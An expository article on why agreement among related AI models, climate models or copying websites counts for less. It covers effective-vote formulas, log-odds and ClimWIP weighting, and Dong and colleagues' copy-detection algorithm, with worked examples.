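# Discounting votes from related AI models: independence weights, dataset fingerprints and provenance records

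## Why agreement between related models counts for less

People often put a question that has a right answer to several AI models and take the majority answer. A group of models combined this way is called an ensemble. The practice rests on an old idea about witnesses and juries, that several people who reach the same conclusion independently are probably right, even though any one of them could be mistaken. AI models are seldom independent. Many learn from overlapping collections of web text, some start from the same published weights (the numbers that training adjusts), and some learn from another model's outputs, which is called distillation. Agreement between such models is therefore weaker evidence than agreement between the same number of independent models. Researchers in several fields have developed ways to estimate how much weaker it is and to count redundant votes for less.

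Suppose five models all answer yes to a yes-or-no question. Each model is right 80% of the time, and yes and no were equally likely beforehand. If the models err independently, each yes multiplies the odds in favour of yes by 4 (0.8 divided by 0.2), so five of them bring the odds to 1,024 to 1. If all five are copies of a single model, the last four answers add no information, and the odds stay at 4 to 1. Most real ensembles fall somewhere between these two cases, and the practical problem is to estimate where a given ensemble falls.

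### Condorcet's jury theorem

The case for majority voting goes back to the jury theorem that the Marquis de Condorcet, a French mathematician, published in 1785. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Jury Theorems* (2021) sets out the modern version. A group chooses between two options by majority. Every voter has the same probability p of being right, p is above one half, and whether one voter is right is independent of whether any other is. Under these conditions, the majority becomes more likely to be right as the (odd) group grows, and its accuracy approaches 100%. With p = 0.6, the majority is right 68% of the time in a group of 5, about 85% in a group of 25, and about 98% in a group of 101. This follows from the law of large numbers, because the share of correct votes in a big group settles close to p, which is more than half. If p is below one half, the majority's accuracy approaches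 zero as the group grows.

The argument depends heavily on the independence condition, which is easy to misread. A secret ballot stops voters from influencing one another, but it doesn't make their votes statistically independent, because the same causes can act on all of them. The encyclopedia entry lists shared evidence, shared concepts and methods, and circumstances unrelated to the question, such as noise or heat. Even if no juror copies another, one juror's wrong verdict makes it more likely that the evidence was misleading, and therefore that the other jurors got it wrong too.

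AI models can make the same mistakes for many reasons. *Auditing Multi-Agent LLM Reasoning Trees Outperforms Majority Vote and LLM-as-Judge* (Yang, Li and colleagues, 2026) points to overlapping training data, similar preferences instilled by later training, and prompts that push every model towards the same starting point. The paper uses the term "confabulation consensus" for several models repeating the same unsupported reasoning and reaching the same wrong answer. Training the models on separate data would not necessarily prevent this. In the mathematical model in *Why Are Experts Correlated?* (Broomell and Budescu, 2009), each expert takes a weighted average of the available pieces of information, and how far the experts agree depends mainly on the correlation among those pieces. Two experts who rely on different pieces will still err together if those pieces contain the same error. Similarly,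 two models that learned from different websites may share a mistake that both websites took from one press release.

### The effective number of votes

The effect of correlation is easiest to calculate for numerical estimates. Suppose n models each estimate the same quantity, with a random error that has mean zero and variance s². Let r be the error correlation, which measures how much two models' errors vary together beyond chance, and assume it is the same for every pair of models. For right-or-wrong answers, each mistake can be scored as 1 and each correct answer as 0. Then r is positive when two models are wrong on the same items more often than their separate error rates would produce by chance.

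The variance of a sum equals the sum of the variances plus the covariance of every ordered pair. Here there are n variances of s² and n(n − 1) ordered pairs, each with covariance rs². Dividing the sum by n to get the average divides the variance by n²:

Variance of the average = [ns² + n(n − 1)rs²] / n² = (s²/n) × [1 + (n − 1)r]

An average of m independent models would have variance s²/m. Setting the two expressions equal and solving for m gives the effective number of votes, the number of independent voters that would carry as much information as the actual, correlated ones:

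m = n / [1 + (n − 1)r]

The formula returns n when r = 0 and 1 when r = 1. For ten models with r = 0.5, it gives 10/5.5, or about 1.8 votes. Adding more models of the same kind hardly helps, because the result can never exceed 1/r, which is 2 in this case. A hundred such models would count as 1.98 votes.

| Error correlation r | 5 models | 10 models | Upper limit (1/r) |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0.1 | 3.6 | 5.3 | 10 |
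| 0.3 | 2.3 | 2.7 | 3.3 |
| 0.5 | 1.7 | 1.8 | 2 |
| 0.8 | 1.2 | 1.2 | 1.25 |

Clemen and Winkler (1985), in *Limits for the Precision and Value of Information from Dependent Sources*, showed that a set of dependent sources is equivalent to a smaller number of independent ones. Broomell and Budescu express this result for equally correlated experts as the formula above. Kohli (2026), in *Nine Judges, Two Effective Votes*, applied the same formula to a panel of nine language models and found that it was equivalent to two independent votes.

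The formula assumes that all pairs of models are about equally correlated, which isn't true when an ensemble includes a few close relatives. For example, an ensemble of four identical copies and one unrelated model, all equally accurate, has six pairs with correlation 1 and four with correlation 0. The mean correlation is 0.6, for which the formula gives 1.47 votes. That is correct for a plain average of the five answers, but anyone who knew which models were copies could count the four as one and get two independent votes. The formula's result measures the loss but doesn't show which models cause it. As a check, Kohli also computes a version that uses every pairwise correlation and doesn't require them to be equal.

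A second limit is that the formula describes the variance of an average, not the accuracy of a majority vote. Pairwise correlations alone do not determine that accuracy. If three models are each right 70% of the time, with zero correlation between any two, the effective number is 3, but the majority's accuracy can be anywhere from 73% to 91%, depending on how often all three fail at once. Under complete independence it would be 78%. The effective number is best read as a measure of redundancy, and an ensemble's accuracy still has to be measured with a test.

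### Log-odds weights and the problem of copies

Condorcet's voters were all equally accurate. When some are more accurate than others, a plain majority wastes information. Shapley and Grofman (1984), in *Optimizing group judgmental accuracy in the presence of interdependencies*, give the rule that is right most often when two options are equally likely at the outset and voters err independently. Each voter of accuracy p gets the weight ln(p/(1 − p)), called the log-odds weight, and the option with the larger total wins. A voter who is right 50% of the time therefore gets weight zero. This rule is equivalent to the calculation in the five-model example, because independent votes multiply the odds and so their logarithms add.

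Log-odds weights can improve accuracy. In one of their examples, two voters are right 90% of the time and three are right 60% of the time. Following one of the best voters gives 90% accuracy, a plain majority of all five gives 87.7%, and the log-odds weights give 92.7%. Under the weighted rule, the two strong voters decide whenever they agree, and the majority of the three weaker voters decides when they don't.

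Shapley and Grofman stress that the rule, surprisingly, bases a voter's weight only on that voter's own accuracy, regardless of who else is in the group. This is convenient when voters are independent, but it is a problem when models are related, because a model keeps its full weight no matter how many copies of it are already voting.

Suppose an ensemble holds one model that is right 80% of the time and four copies of a model that is right 60% of the time. The strong model's weight is ln 4, or 1.39, and each copy's weight is ln 1.5, or 0.41. The copies' combined weight is 4 × 0.41, or about 1.6, which exceeds the strong model's weight. The ensemble therefore always gives the copies' answer and is right 60% of the time, 20 percentage points worse than the strong model alone. The four copies contain the information of one vote, so their combined weight should be 0.41. With that weight, the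 ensemble would follow the strong model whenever they disagree.

Shapley and Grofman proposed dividing correlated voters into blocs, so that votes may be correlated within a bloc but are independent, or nearly so, between blocs. The next step is to find the best voting rule within each bloc, measure the bloc's accuracy under that rule, and give the whole bloc the log-odds weight for that accuracy. This lets near-copies still contribute something. If the four weak models differed a little, and their internal majority were right 63% of the time, the bloc's weight would rise from 0.41 to 0.53. The procedure doesn't identify the blocs, so somebody has to know or guess which models belong together.

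### Why agreement does not reveal who is related

Raw agreement can't reliably identify the blocs, because accurate models often give the same answer even when they are independent. Two independent models that are each right 95% of the time will agree on about 90% of two-option questions, nearly always because both are right. Two independent models that are each right 60% of the time will agree on only 52%. A discount based on raw agreement would therefore penalize the most accurate models in the ensemble most.

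Dietrich and Spiekermann (2013) explain in *Independent Opinions?* that competent jurors' opinions are correlated because they respond to the same fact, whether the defendant did it. One juror's guilty vote makes guilt more likely and so makes a second guilty vote more likely, even with no contact between the jurors and no flaw in either. Arguments for majority voting need voters to be right or wrong independently of one another once the truth is fixed, but they don't need the opinions themselves to be independent. The concern is therefore shared mistakes rather than agreement in general.

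But even unrelated models can make the same mistakes, because some questions are harder than others. Engineers met this problem when they had separate teams write the same safety-critical program, hoping that the versions would not fail together. *Modelling software design diversity* (Littlewood, Popov and Strigini, 2001) describes a 1985 model by Eckhardt and Lee in which each input has a difficulty, the probability that a randomly chosen program fails on it. In this model, two independently written programs fail independently on any particular input. Across all inputs, though, the probability that both fail equals the square of the average difficulty plus the variance of the difficulty. Unless every input is equally hard, the programs fail together more often than they would if their failures were independent across all inputs.

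Misleading questions can strongly correlate the errors of models that have no common ancestor. Suppose two such models answer a set of questions, 80% of them easy and 20% misleading. Each model errs on 10% of the easy questions and 90% of the misleading ones, so each is wrong on 26% overall. If their errors were independent, both would be wrong on 6.8% of the questions. Instead, both are wrong on 17%, which makes the error correlation 0.53 and caps any ensemble of such models at 1.9 effective votes. Dietrich and Spiekermann prove that, in a set-up like this one, the accuracy of a majority vote rises with the number of voters only as far as the share of easy questions. A single model here is right 74% of the time, and a majority vote among any number of them stays below 80%.

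Treating the easy and the misleading questions separately would restore independence within each group. But Condorcet's conclusion would still fail on the misleading questions, because each model is right less than half the time and extra votes make the majority worse. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy describes the theorem's two premises as being in tension, because the more one holds fixed to make voters independent, the less plausible it becomes that they always do better than chance.

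### Lineage and errors

Models can be independent in their lineage or in their errors. Lineage covers everything that went into making a model: its starting weights, training data, teacher models and later training. Voting requires only that the errors be independent. Littlewood and colleagues draw a similar distinction for software, between diversity in how teams work, in the programs they write, and in when those programs fail. Only diversity in when programs fail gives any protection, and the other two are ways of trying to achieve it.

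Unrelated models can fail together, as the example of the misleading questions shows, and two models descended from the same starting weights can go wrong on different questions after different later training. Shared lineage is a reason to expect correlated errors, but the strength of that reason has to be measured. Someone who knows the models' ancestry can use it before any answers have been checked, and it stays the same whatever the question is. Measuring error correlation, by contrast, requires a set of questions with known answers, and the result may not carry over to other kinds of question.

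Three groups of methods deal with different parts of the problem. Independence weighting gives a model's vote less weight the more it duplicates other voters. In *Hidden Clones*, for instance, Bugaud (2026) divides each model's log-odds weight by a power of the size of its model family. A model family is a group of models with a common developer, architecture or base model, depending on the study. Dataset fingerprinting computes a short summary of a dataset from its content, so that two owners can check whether their datasets overlap without sharing them. A related technique looks for a model fingerprint, features of a model's weights or outputs that survive further training and can reveal its ancestor. Provenance stamping attaches a record to a model, dataset or claim, stating what its maker derived it from.

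These methods came from separate fields. Climate scientists and researchers working on web data were discounting related sources before language models existed. Fingerprinting developed from the detection of duplicate documents, and provenance records from the record-keeping of archives and software suppliers. A fingerprint can show that two datasets overlap or that one model descends from another. A provenance record can identify a parent that no test would have found, provided whoever wrote it was honest and thorough. Neither gives a value for r, so turning a family tree into voting weights requires measuring or assuming how the models' errors correlate.

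## Climate projections: weighting models by performance and independence

Climate models are programs that simulate the atmosphere, ocean, land and ice. They use physical laws where possible and approximate processes, such as cloud formation, that are too small to compute directly. In the Coupled Model Intercomparison Project (CMIP), research centres around the world run the same experiments on their models and publish the results. The latest completed round is CMIP6, which followed CMIP5 and CMIP3. Researchers long averaged the models with equal weight, a practice they call model democracy. But CMIP accepts whatever models the centres submit and does not select them for independence.

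### Why the ensemble contains near-copies

Few centres have the resources to write every part of a climate model, so they borrow components. *Developing Guidelines for Working with Multi-Model Ensembles in CMIP* (Katzenberger, Perez-Carrasquilla et al., 2025) gives the example of a scheme for calculating how radiation passes through clouds, which models from the United States, Canada, Britain and Norway all use. Some centres also submit several versions of one model, for instance at high and low resolution, or with and without interactive vegetation. If every version has equal weight, a centre that submits more versions gets more votes.

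In *Climate model genealogy* (2011), Masson and Knutti reconstructed these relationships from the models' output alone. They used hierarchical clustering, which joins the most similar models first and then joins the resulting groups into larger ones. Clustering the models by their patterns of temperature or rainfall recovered many known relationships. It showed strong similarity between models from the same institution, models with versions of the same atmospheric component, and successive versions of one model.

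Kuma, Bender and Jönsson (2022), in *Climate model code genealogy and its relation to climate feedbacks and sensitivity*, instead traced ancestry through publications and model documentation. Their family tree covers 167 models, 114 of which took part in CMIP. It mainly follows the code for atmospheric physics, because differences in how models simulate clouds account for most of the differences in the warming they project. They define a model family as all the models descended from the same oldest ancestor, except that they split one very large family whose two branches separated in the 1980s. This gave 14 families in the 2022 draft, while Kuma (2023), under the same title, counts 12 main ones.

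Three model families supply about 70% of the model runs in CMIP6, up from 52% in CMIP5. Kuma and colleagues attribute the size of a family largely to how easily other centres can get its code. The largest family has public source code, and European centres widely license a model from the second largest, but neither fact is much evidence of accuracy. Kuma and colleagues also cite an earlier estimate by Pennell and Reichler that the 24 models of CMIP3 were equivalent to about 8 independent ones.

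The simplest correction gives every family the same total weight and divides it among the members, much like Bugaud's approach for language models. Kuma and colleagues also tried a finer version, which starts with equal weights for the oldest ancestors and divides them at each branch of the tree. They applied it to climate sensitivity, the eventual warming after carbon dioxide doubles. Average sensitivity was 0.47 °C higher in CMIP6 than in CMIP5 when all runs had equal weight, but only 0.06 °C higher with the ancestry weights. Much of the apparent increase may therefore come from extra copies of sensitive models.

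This doesn't prove that the weighted averages are closer to the truth, since two generations of models can agree and both be wrong. The same weights also widened the gap between generations in the initial heating effect of doubled carbon dioxide. An institution's name is a poor guide to whose code it runs. Ancestry weights cut the overall difference between the two generations' climate feedbacks by about 45%, but weighting each institution equally increased it by more than a third.

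### The weighting rule

A rule based on output needs no family tree. Knutti, Sedláček and colleagues (2017), in *A climate model projection weighting scheme accounting for performance and interdependence*, proposed one that combines a model's accuracy with its similarity to the rest of the ensemble. Later versions go by the name ClimWIP, for climate model weighting by independence and performance. The weight of model i is:

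wᵢ = exp(−Dᵢ² / σ_D²) / [1 + Σ exp(−Sᵢⱼ² / σ_S²)]

The sum runs over every other model j. Dᵢ is the distance between model i and the observations, and Sᵢⱼ is the distance between models i and j. Both are typically root-mean-square differences, meaning the square root of the average squared difference across places or times. The constant widths σ_D and σ_S set how quickly the terms shrink with distance. The final step divides each weight by the total of all the weights so that they add up to 1.

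The numerator measures performance, equalling 1 for a model that matches the observations exactly and falling towards zero as its distance from the observations grows. The denominator counts how many times the model effectively appears in the ensemble. The model itself contributes 1, and every other model adds between 0, if it is very different, and 1, if it is identical.

In an ensemble of two identical models and one that is very different from both, all equally close to the observations, the numerators are equal and cancel out. Each identical model has a denominator of 1 + 1 + 0 = 2, and the distinct model has a denominator of 1 + 0 + 0 = 1. The raw weights are therefore 1/2, 1/2 and 1, and dividing by their total gives 1/4, 1/4 and 1/2. The two copies share one vote, and ten copies would each get a tenth of a vote.

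Partial similarity earns a partial discount. For two equally accurate models with no other close neighbours, the rule gives these values:

| Distance between the two models | Similarity term | Votes the pair gets together |
|---|---|---|
| 0 (identical) | 1.00 | 1.00 |
| Half of σ_S | 0.78 | 1.12 |
| Equal to σ_S | 0.37 | 1.46 |
| Twice σ_S | 0.02 | 1.96 |

Unlike a log-odds weight, this weight also depends on which other models are present, and nobody has to sort the models into blocs beforehand.

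Knutti and colleagues state that adding an identical copy of a model leaves the result unchanged. This is exactly true only if no other model partly resembles the copied one. Suppose two equally good models are one σ_S apart, so each has half the weight. A copy of the first adds 1 to the first model's denominator and 0.37 to the second's. The first model and its copy together then have 59% of the weight. Without the discount they would have 67%, so the rule removes about half of the distortion.

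### Choosing the widths

A small σ_D concentrates the weight on the few models nearest to the observations, and a large one weights the models almost equally, as in model democracy. Nobody can check a projection for 2100 yet, so Knutti and colleagues set σ_D with a "perfect model" test. They treated each model's output in turn as reality, weighted the other models by how well they matched its past, and compared the weighted projection with its future. The 5–95% range should contain that future about 90% of the time, and the smallest σ_D that met this standard was 0.37. Smaller values improved the best estimate but made the ranges too narrow.

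Related models can also distort this test. When one model's output is treated as the truth and a near-copy stays in the ensemble, the rule gives the copy a high weight and the projection looks more accurate than it should. With only one model per institution, the test gave a width of 0.57 and uncertainty ranges about 20% wider. Knutti and colleagues kept 0.37 because the larger value might be too cautious. The choice can greatly change individual models' weights. If one model is at distance 0.4 from the observations and another at 0.8, the first gets 33 times the second's performance weight with a width of 0.37, but only 4.4 times with 0.57.

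If the independence width, σ_S, is very small, all the models count as unrelated, and if it is very large, they all count as copies of one another. In both cases they get nearly equal independence weights, so only intermediate values distinguish clusters of related models from isolated ones. Knutti and colleagues used 0.5 and found that their results depended only weakly on this value.

The authors tested the weighting on Arctic sea ice. Some models simulated almost no September ice in the present day, while others simulated more in 2100 than satellites observe now. Under a moderate emissions scenario, the weighted ensemble indicated a nearly ice-free September by 2100, whereas the full ensemble's range was too wide to show whether this would happen. But the authors warn that for many other projections it is hard to identify which measurements are relevant, and that equal weights may then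 be the safest choice.

### The effect on projected warming

Brunner, Pendergrass and colleagues (2020), in *Reduced global warming from CMIP6 projections when weighting models by performance and independence*, applied the rule to global temperature, using 129 runs from 33 CMIP6 models. They judged performance over 1980–2014 on five measurements: the temperature trend, which made up half of the total, and the spatial patterns and variability of temperature and of sea-level air pressure. They judged independence by comparing the models' average maps of temperature and pressure. They set σ_S to 0.54 using known duplicates, which were available because many centres had run one model several times from slightly different starting conditions. A version of the perfect model test gave 0.43 for σ_D.

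A test of the whole method treated each of 27 older CMIP5 models in turn as reality and removed its direct relatives from the CMIP6 ensemble. The score compared the entire projected distribution with the CMIP5 model's outcome. Weighting improved the median score by 12% to 22%, depending on the scenario and period. It made the projection worse in about 15% of cases, by up to about 25%.

With real observations, weighting lowered the average projected warming between 1995–2014 and 2081–2100 from 4.1 °C to 3.7 °C under a very high emissions scenario, and narrowed the authors' 66% likely range by 13%. Under a low emissions scenario, it lowered the average by 0.1 °C, to 1.0 °C.

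Most of this change appears to come from the performance weights. Brunner and colleagues attribute the lower average to the poor performance scores of several models that project strong warming. The best performer received about four times the weight it would have under equal weighting, while the three worst received less than a twentieth. Independence weights changed most models' influence by less than half. The main exceptions were two Japanese models, MIROC6 and MIROC-ES2L, which resembled no other model in the ensemble. Independence more than doubled MIROC6's weight. It raised MIROC-ES2L's weight by a similar factor, but that weight stayed close to zero because the rule multiplies independence by performance and the model had matched the observations badly.

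The paper gives no warming figure for either factor alone, so the 0.4 °C cannot be divided exactly between them. Its skill tests don't isolate the effect of independence either, because the test with performance weights only and the test with both kinds of weights used different models as the pretended reality. A 2015 comparison by Haughton and colleagues, summarized by Kuma and colleagues, provides better evidence. In that comparison, performance weights improved the ensemble's mean but worsened its estimate of the spread, while dependence weights improved both.

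Brunner and colleagues tested whether the discount detects copies by entering one run of MIROC6 as if it were a new model. MIROC6's own weight fell by almost half, and no other model's weight changed. When they did the same with the German model MPI-ESM1-2-HR, its weight fell by only about 20%. The formula gives roughly that drop for a model whose denominator is already near 4, and this model had many relatives. The weights of several relatives also fell, and most of these shared an atmospheric component with it. But the weight of a Japanese model, MRI-ESM2-0, fell too, although it has no obvious connection to the German one.

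### When similar models are both right

The MRI-ESM2-0 result could reflect a hidden relationship or two unrelated teams arriving at similar answers. Knutti and colleagues acknowledge this problem. As independent models improve, they all move closer to reality and therefore to one another, so the rule may penalize them for becoming more accurate.

This happens because the rule measures similarity by the distance between two models, and subtracting the same observations from both does not change that distance. S therefore measures how much the models' errors differ, but not how large the errors are. Two models are at distance zero if both are exactly right or if both are 3 °C too warm in all the same places, but only the shared error is good evidence of a common cause.

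Knutti and colleagues reply that the problem is small in practice, because duplicates were much closer to one another than typical models were to the observations. A rough calculation supports them for models with large errors. If two models have unrelated errors of equal size D, the distance between them is about 1.4 × D. With D = 1 and σ_S = 0.5, the similarity term is below 0.001 and the models lose almost no weight. If D falls to 0.35, each loses about 27% of its weight, so the objection becomes more serious as models improve. Knutti and colleagues say that a similarity measure based on correlation would avoid the penalty but discard information about absolute differences.

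A second reply is to choose measurements that reveal shared ancestry. Following work by Merrifield and colleagues (2020), Brunner and colleagues used different measurements for independence and for performance. Their independence maps keep each model's overall offset in temperature and pressure, which is unrelated to how much warming the model projects but can indicate shared code. Clustering on these maps always grouped models with known shared components or a common origin. This makes it more plausible that the discount mostly applies to models that are actually related, though it can't rule out an occasional false match.

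Discounting by code ancestry avoids penalizing accidental agreement, but it can err in other ways. A centre may build on an existing model because that model is good, and descendants can drift apart. The two MIROC models share a centre and some components, yet their output differed so much that adding a copy of one did not affect the other's weight. Abramowitz (2018), in *Qualitative Differences in Attempts to Account for Climate Model Dependence*, notes that the field has no agreed measure of independence. Some methods do the opposite of ClimWIP and give extra weight to models near the ensemble's average, on the theory that agreement indicates reliability.

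### Fitting the ensemble as a whole

A newer approach has no separate independence term and instead chooses weights so that the weighted average of all the models matches the observations. *On combining climate models into weighted ensembles* (Grusdt, Perrette and Robinson, 2026) compares this approach with weighting each model by its own performance. In one test, two artificial models were each perfect in a different half of the globe and had the same pattern of errors in the other half. The best combination gives each model half the weight. A second version of the test used ten copies of the second model. Scoring the models individually, with no discount for similarity, reduced the first model's weight to 1/11. Fitting the ensemble as a whole kept it at one half, because splitting weight among identical copies doesn't change the average.

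They argue that this may make independence weights unnecessary. It also helps with the convergence problem, since the errors of two accurate models partly cancel if they are unrelated, and both models remain useful. But the method tends to understate uncertainty. It produces many possible sets of weights, and the resulting averages vary less than the individual models do. How much less depends strongly on which sets of weights the researcher treats as plausible at the start.

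Other recent work still mostly ignores how models are related. Jiang, Shi and Raftery (2026), in *Estimating Climate Sensitivity Using Bayesian Model Averaging for CMIP Models*, weight CMIP6 models by their fit to observed temperatures. They group 51 runs into 37 "model families" by base model name alone, so CESM2 and CESM2-WACCM count as two families, although Brunner and colleagues describe them as differing in a single component. *ClimateBench v2.0* (2026) describes schemes that account for both performance and dependence as promising for specific applications, but finds no consensus on how present-day observations should constrain projections more broadly.

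### Observations and ancestry

Climate researchers have a long observational record and partly documented model ancestry, both of which people who combine language models often lack. Brunner and colleagues could compare every model's output with 35 years of global maps of the same quantities, while a user who asks several language models a new question usually has no comparable history for it. Published descriptions of climate models also let researchers check whether a similarity measure identifies models that are actually related, and repeated runs supply known duplicates. Developers of language models often keep their training data private, and sometimes don't disclose whether they used a teacher model.

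The observational record is an imperfect test of climate models, however. Katzenberger and colleagues point out that centres often adjust their models to fit the same observations that others later use to judge them, and that past performance correlates only weakly with the size of the projected change. Language models are easier to check in this respect, because a tester can write new questions with known answers and count each model's mistakes the same day.

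## Web sources: detecting copiers by the errors they share

Websites often copy facts from one another without saying so, and if enough sites copy a mistake, a majority vote will select it. Anyone who checks a book's authors or a flight's arrival time on many sites therefore faces a problem like that of a climate scientist with several versions of one model. *Integrating Conflicting Data* (Dong, Berti-Equille and Srivastava, 2009) proposes a method that identifies probable copiers and probable truths together, using only what the sites list, without an answer key or a record of who copied whom. Because the method relies mostly on the errors that sources share, it avoids the main weakness of the climate rule, which can penalize two models for both being right.

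### Five websites and five researchers

In their example, five websites, here called A to E, list where five database researchers work. Site A is right about everyone. Sites D and E copied from site C, and E introduced an error of its own.

| Researcher | A (all correct) | B | C | D | E |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Stonebraker | MIT | Berkeley | MIT | MIT | Microsoft |
| DeWitt | Microsoft Research | Microsoft Research | Wisconsin | Wisconsin | Wisconsin |
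| Bernstein | Microsoft Research | Microsoft Research | Microsoft Research | Microsoft Research | Microsoft Research |
| Carey | UC Irvine | AT&T | BEA | BEA | BEA |
| Halevy | Google | Google | Washington | Washington | Washington |

A majority vote gets DeWitt, Carey and Halevy wrong, each time because the two copies, D and E, repeat site C's mistake. Dong, Berti-Equille and Srivastava (2015), in *Data Fusion*, point out that a vote among A, B and C alone would get four researchers right and tie on Carey. But a user who sees only the table doesn't know that D and E are copies. Counting agreements is not enough to identify them, because A and B also agree on three of the five researchers.

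### Why shared mistakes are evidence of copying

A and B agree only on true values, whereas C, D and E agree on three false ones. A question like "where does Halevy work?" has one right answer and many wrong ones, so two careful sites will often both give the right answer, but two sites that make errors independently will seldom give the same wrong one. In *Sailing the Information Ocean with Awareness of Currents*, Berti-Equille, Das Sarma and colleagues compare detecting copiers by their shared errors to how teachers spot copying in a multiple-choice quiz.

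Bayes' rule turns this into numbers. Suppose that each site is wrong about 20% of its facts, that every fact has 100 equally likely wrong values, and that a copier takes 80% of its values from the other site and finds the rest itself. For any one fact, the possible outcomes have these probabilities:

| The two sites list | If independent | If one copies | Effect on the odds of copying |
|---|---|---|---|
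| The same true value | 0.64 | 0.77 | Multiplied by 1.2 |
| The same false value | 0.0004 | 0.16 | Multiplied by 400 |
| Different values | 0.36 | 0.07 | Divided by 5 |

In the second row, two independent sites are both wrong with probability 0.2 × 0.2 = 0.04, and their wrong values match one time in 100. A copier repeats an error whenever it copies a wrong value, which happens with probability 0.8 × 0.2 = 0.16.

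Suppose two sites give values for the same ten facts, agreeing on eight and disagreeing on two. Before comparing them, we put the chance that one copies the other at 20%. If all eight shared values are true, the probability of copying falls to about 4%. If one of the eight is false, it rises to about 93%.

The evidence is this strong only if there are many ways to be wrong. On a yes-or-no question, where two wrong sites must give the same wrong answer, a shared error multiplies the odds of copying by only 4.2. The evidence is also weaker when one mistake is common. If half of all errors on a fact were the same misprint, the average factor would fall from 400 to about 16. Dong and colleagues' basic model treats all wrong values as equally likely, but they describe an extension that allows for uneven errors.

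The sites' accuracy matters too. In *Scaling up Copy Detection*, Li, Dong and colleagues consider two sites that are each wrong 80% of the time, with 50 possible wrong values per fact. One shared error still multiplies the odds of copying by about 49. For two sites that are 99% accurate, a shared true value raises the odds by only about 1%.

### The algorithm

Detecting shared errors requires knowing which values are false, but deciding which values are false requires knowing whose votes to discount. The algorithm gets round this by starting from rough guesses and repeatedly improving them:

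1. Assume at first that all sites are equally accurate. For every pair, estimate the probability that one copies the other.
2. Add up the votes for each value, counting probable copies for less.
3. Turn the totals into a probability that each value is true.
4. Re-estimate each site's accuracy as the average probability that its values are true.
5. Repeat with the new estimates until the accuracies settle.

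In step 2, the algorithm takes the sites that list a given value one at a time. The first gets a full vote. For each site already counted, a later site's vote shrinks by this factor:

1 − (copy rate × probability of dependence)

The copy rate is the share of a copier's values that are copied, and the probability of dependence comes from step 1. With a copy rate of 0.8 and a 0.9 probability of dependence, the second site counts as 1 − (0.8 × 0.9) = 0.28 of a vote. A third site that is as closely tied to each of the first two counts as 0.28 × 0.28, or about 0.08. With the first site's full vote, the three sites total 1.36 votes.

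Even a site that is certain to be a copier keeps 0.2 of a vote here, since it may have found this particular value itself. Taking the sites in sequence approximates the total vote without considering every possible pattern of copying. Dong and colleagues prove that the approximation is always between the exact total and 1.5 times that total. In their worked example, it gives 2.14 votes, and the exact total is 2.08.

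The full version also multiplies each discounted vote by ln(nA/(1 − A)), where A is the site's accuracy and n is the number of possible wrong values. When n is 1, this is the log-odds weight. The discount reduces the effect of repeated votes, which the log-odds weight alone does not do.

In the first round of the five-site example, A and B get a 0.87 probability of dependence because the algorithm hasn't yet identified their shared values as true. The pairs among C, D and E get 0.99. For Halevy, Google has 1 + (1 − 0.8 × 0.87) = 1.30 votes and Washington has about 1.25 from three sites, so Google wins narrowly. Once the algorithm treats Google as the true value, the agreement between A and B is weaker evidence of copying, and their probability of dependence drops to 0.18. Google's total rises to about 1.85.

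This gets every researcher right except Carey, for whom BEA wins with 1.25 votes, against one each for UC Irvine and AT&T. Estimating each site's accuracy as well corrects this error. Site A gains weight because its other answers keep winning, so UC Irvine overtakes BEA in the fourth round. After 11 rounds, the estimated accuracies are 97% for A, 61% for B, 40% for C and D, and 21% for E. The true figures are 100%, 60%, 40%, 40% and 20%.

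The narrow first-round win shows why the discount must apply from the start. If a much-copied site wins the early votes, its errors count as truths, and the copies then look like accurate sites that happen to agree. The version without accuracy estimates always settles on an answer, but the full version can swing back and forth between two answers and is stopped when this is detected.

### The bookstore experiment

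The main test on real data used AbeBooks.com, a website that lists books from many online bookstores. The data covered 1,263 computer-science books and 24,364 listings from 877 stores, and the task was to find each book's authors. Each book had an average of 19 listings and four different author lists. Dong and colleagues checked the results for 100 randomly chosen books against the covers. They counted a list as wrong if any author was missing, extra, misspelled or misplaced.

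| Method | Correct author lists |
|---|---|
| Majority vote | 71% |
| Weighting by accuracy only | 79% |
| Discounting copies only | 83% |
| Both | 87% |
| Both, with partial credit for similar lists | 89% |

The discount therefore added 12 percentage points to a plain vote and 8 to an accuracy-weighted one. With only 100 books, the last step in the table is a difference of two books and could be chance. The main result has more support from the 143 of the 1,263 books on which the majority vote and the method with both corrections disagreed. A check of those 143 found that the new method was right on 119 and the majority on 15.

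The experiment did not test whether the stores had really copied. The version with partial credit flagged 508 of the 2,916 pairs of stores with at least ten books in common as probably dependent, but there was no list of actual copiers to compare them with. Popularity was a poor sign of quality, since a vote among only the ten stores with the most apparent copiers got 58% of the author lists right.

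### Stock prices and flight times

Li, Dong and colleagues (2015), in *Truth Finding on the Deep Web*, ran a harder test on 55 stock-market sites and 38 flight-status sites. Some of these sites openly used a partner's data or passed their visitors' searches on to another site. The researchers could therefore remove known copiers by hand and compare the result with automatic detection. These are the results for one day's data:

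| Method | Flights | Stocks |
|---|---|---|
| Majority vote | 86.4% | 90.8% |
| Majority vote without the known copiers | 92.7% | 92.3% |
| Accuracy weights, no copy detection | 84.4% | 91.1% |
| Accuracy weights with copy detection | 94.3% | 89.2% |

Many of the copied flight sites were inaccurate, and one group of four was right only 53% of the time. Weighting by accuracy alone did worse than a plain vote on flights, because groups of copiers outvoted better sites, appeared accurate as a result, and gained more weight. Copy detection prevented this. Over a month of flight data, its answers were correct 98.7% of the time on average, against 88.7% for majority voting.

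On stocks, however, copy detection made the results worse. The method counted even values very close to the truth as false, so when two sites listed the same near-correct figure, it treated this as a shared error and inferred copying that had not happened. When given the known copiers and measured accuracies, the same method scored 95.8% on stocks, the best result of any method in the study. The fault therefore lay mainly in estimating which sites copied and how accurate each was, not in discounting copies. The stock figures call for some caution because the answer key was itself a vote among five popular financial sites.

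### Direction, partial copying and chains

Shared errors show that two sites are related but not which one copied. Dong and colleagues infer the direction of copying from differences in accuracy. If a site is 95% accurate on the facts that only it lists but 60% accurate on those it shares with a second site, it probably copied the shared ones. This method can't identify the copier when two sites are equally accurate throughout. The total vote for a value is then the same whichever site counts first, but anyone tracing an error to its origin still needs to know which site copied.

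A 2010 follow-up by Dong, Berti-Equille and colleagues, *Global Detection of Complex Copying Relationships Between Sources*, added other clues, such as formatting. A site that writes one author as "Last, First" and another as "First Last" may have copied from two places.

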